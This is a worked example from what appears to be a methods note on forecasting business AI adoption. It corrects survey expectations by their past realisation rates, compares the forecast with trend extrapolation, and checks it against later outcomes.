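The following example is an illustration, not a test of the method. It uses BTOS figures from late 2025, when the outcome was still unknown. In the last four surveys of that year, 17.5% of businesses used AI on average and about 21% expected to within six months, a rise of 3.5 points. By then, three earlier expectations had outcomes. About 54% of the expected rise had happened after September 2023 (the middle of the possible range), 45% after April 2024 and roughly 100% after January 2025. The average is 66%, so

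forecast = 17.5 + 0.66 × 3.5 = 19.8%.

The trend gives a wide range for comparison. AI use had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, under the old question. Another half-year at that pace would take it to about 19.5%. But the same rise was also growth of 68%, and continuing at that rate would give

17.5 × √1.68 = 22.7%.

The two answers differ because the new question had raised the measured level, and nobody yet knew whether the yearly rise in percentage points would also be larger.

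The result of checking the forecast against payments data would have depended on when it was done. An analyst who saw Ramp's flat figure for November would have been inclined to lower the forecast, but to raise it a month later, after the biggest rise since April.

Actual use averaged 20.9% in the four surveys 26 weeks later. The forecast of 19.8% was 1.1 points too low, while a no-change forecast was 3.4 points too low. But businesses' own uncorrected expectation of 21% was almost exactly right.

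The correction failed because the earlier shares came from a period when AI use was growing more slowly. An analyst repeating the exercise now would add two results, about 97% for late 2025 and at least 150% for April 2026. These raise the average share to at least 89%, so the correction would be small. If adoption then slowed as it did in 2024, the new forecast would be too high.
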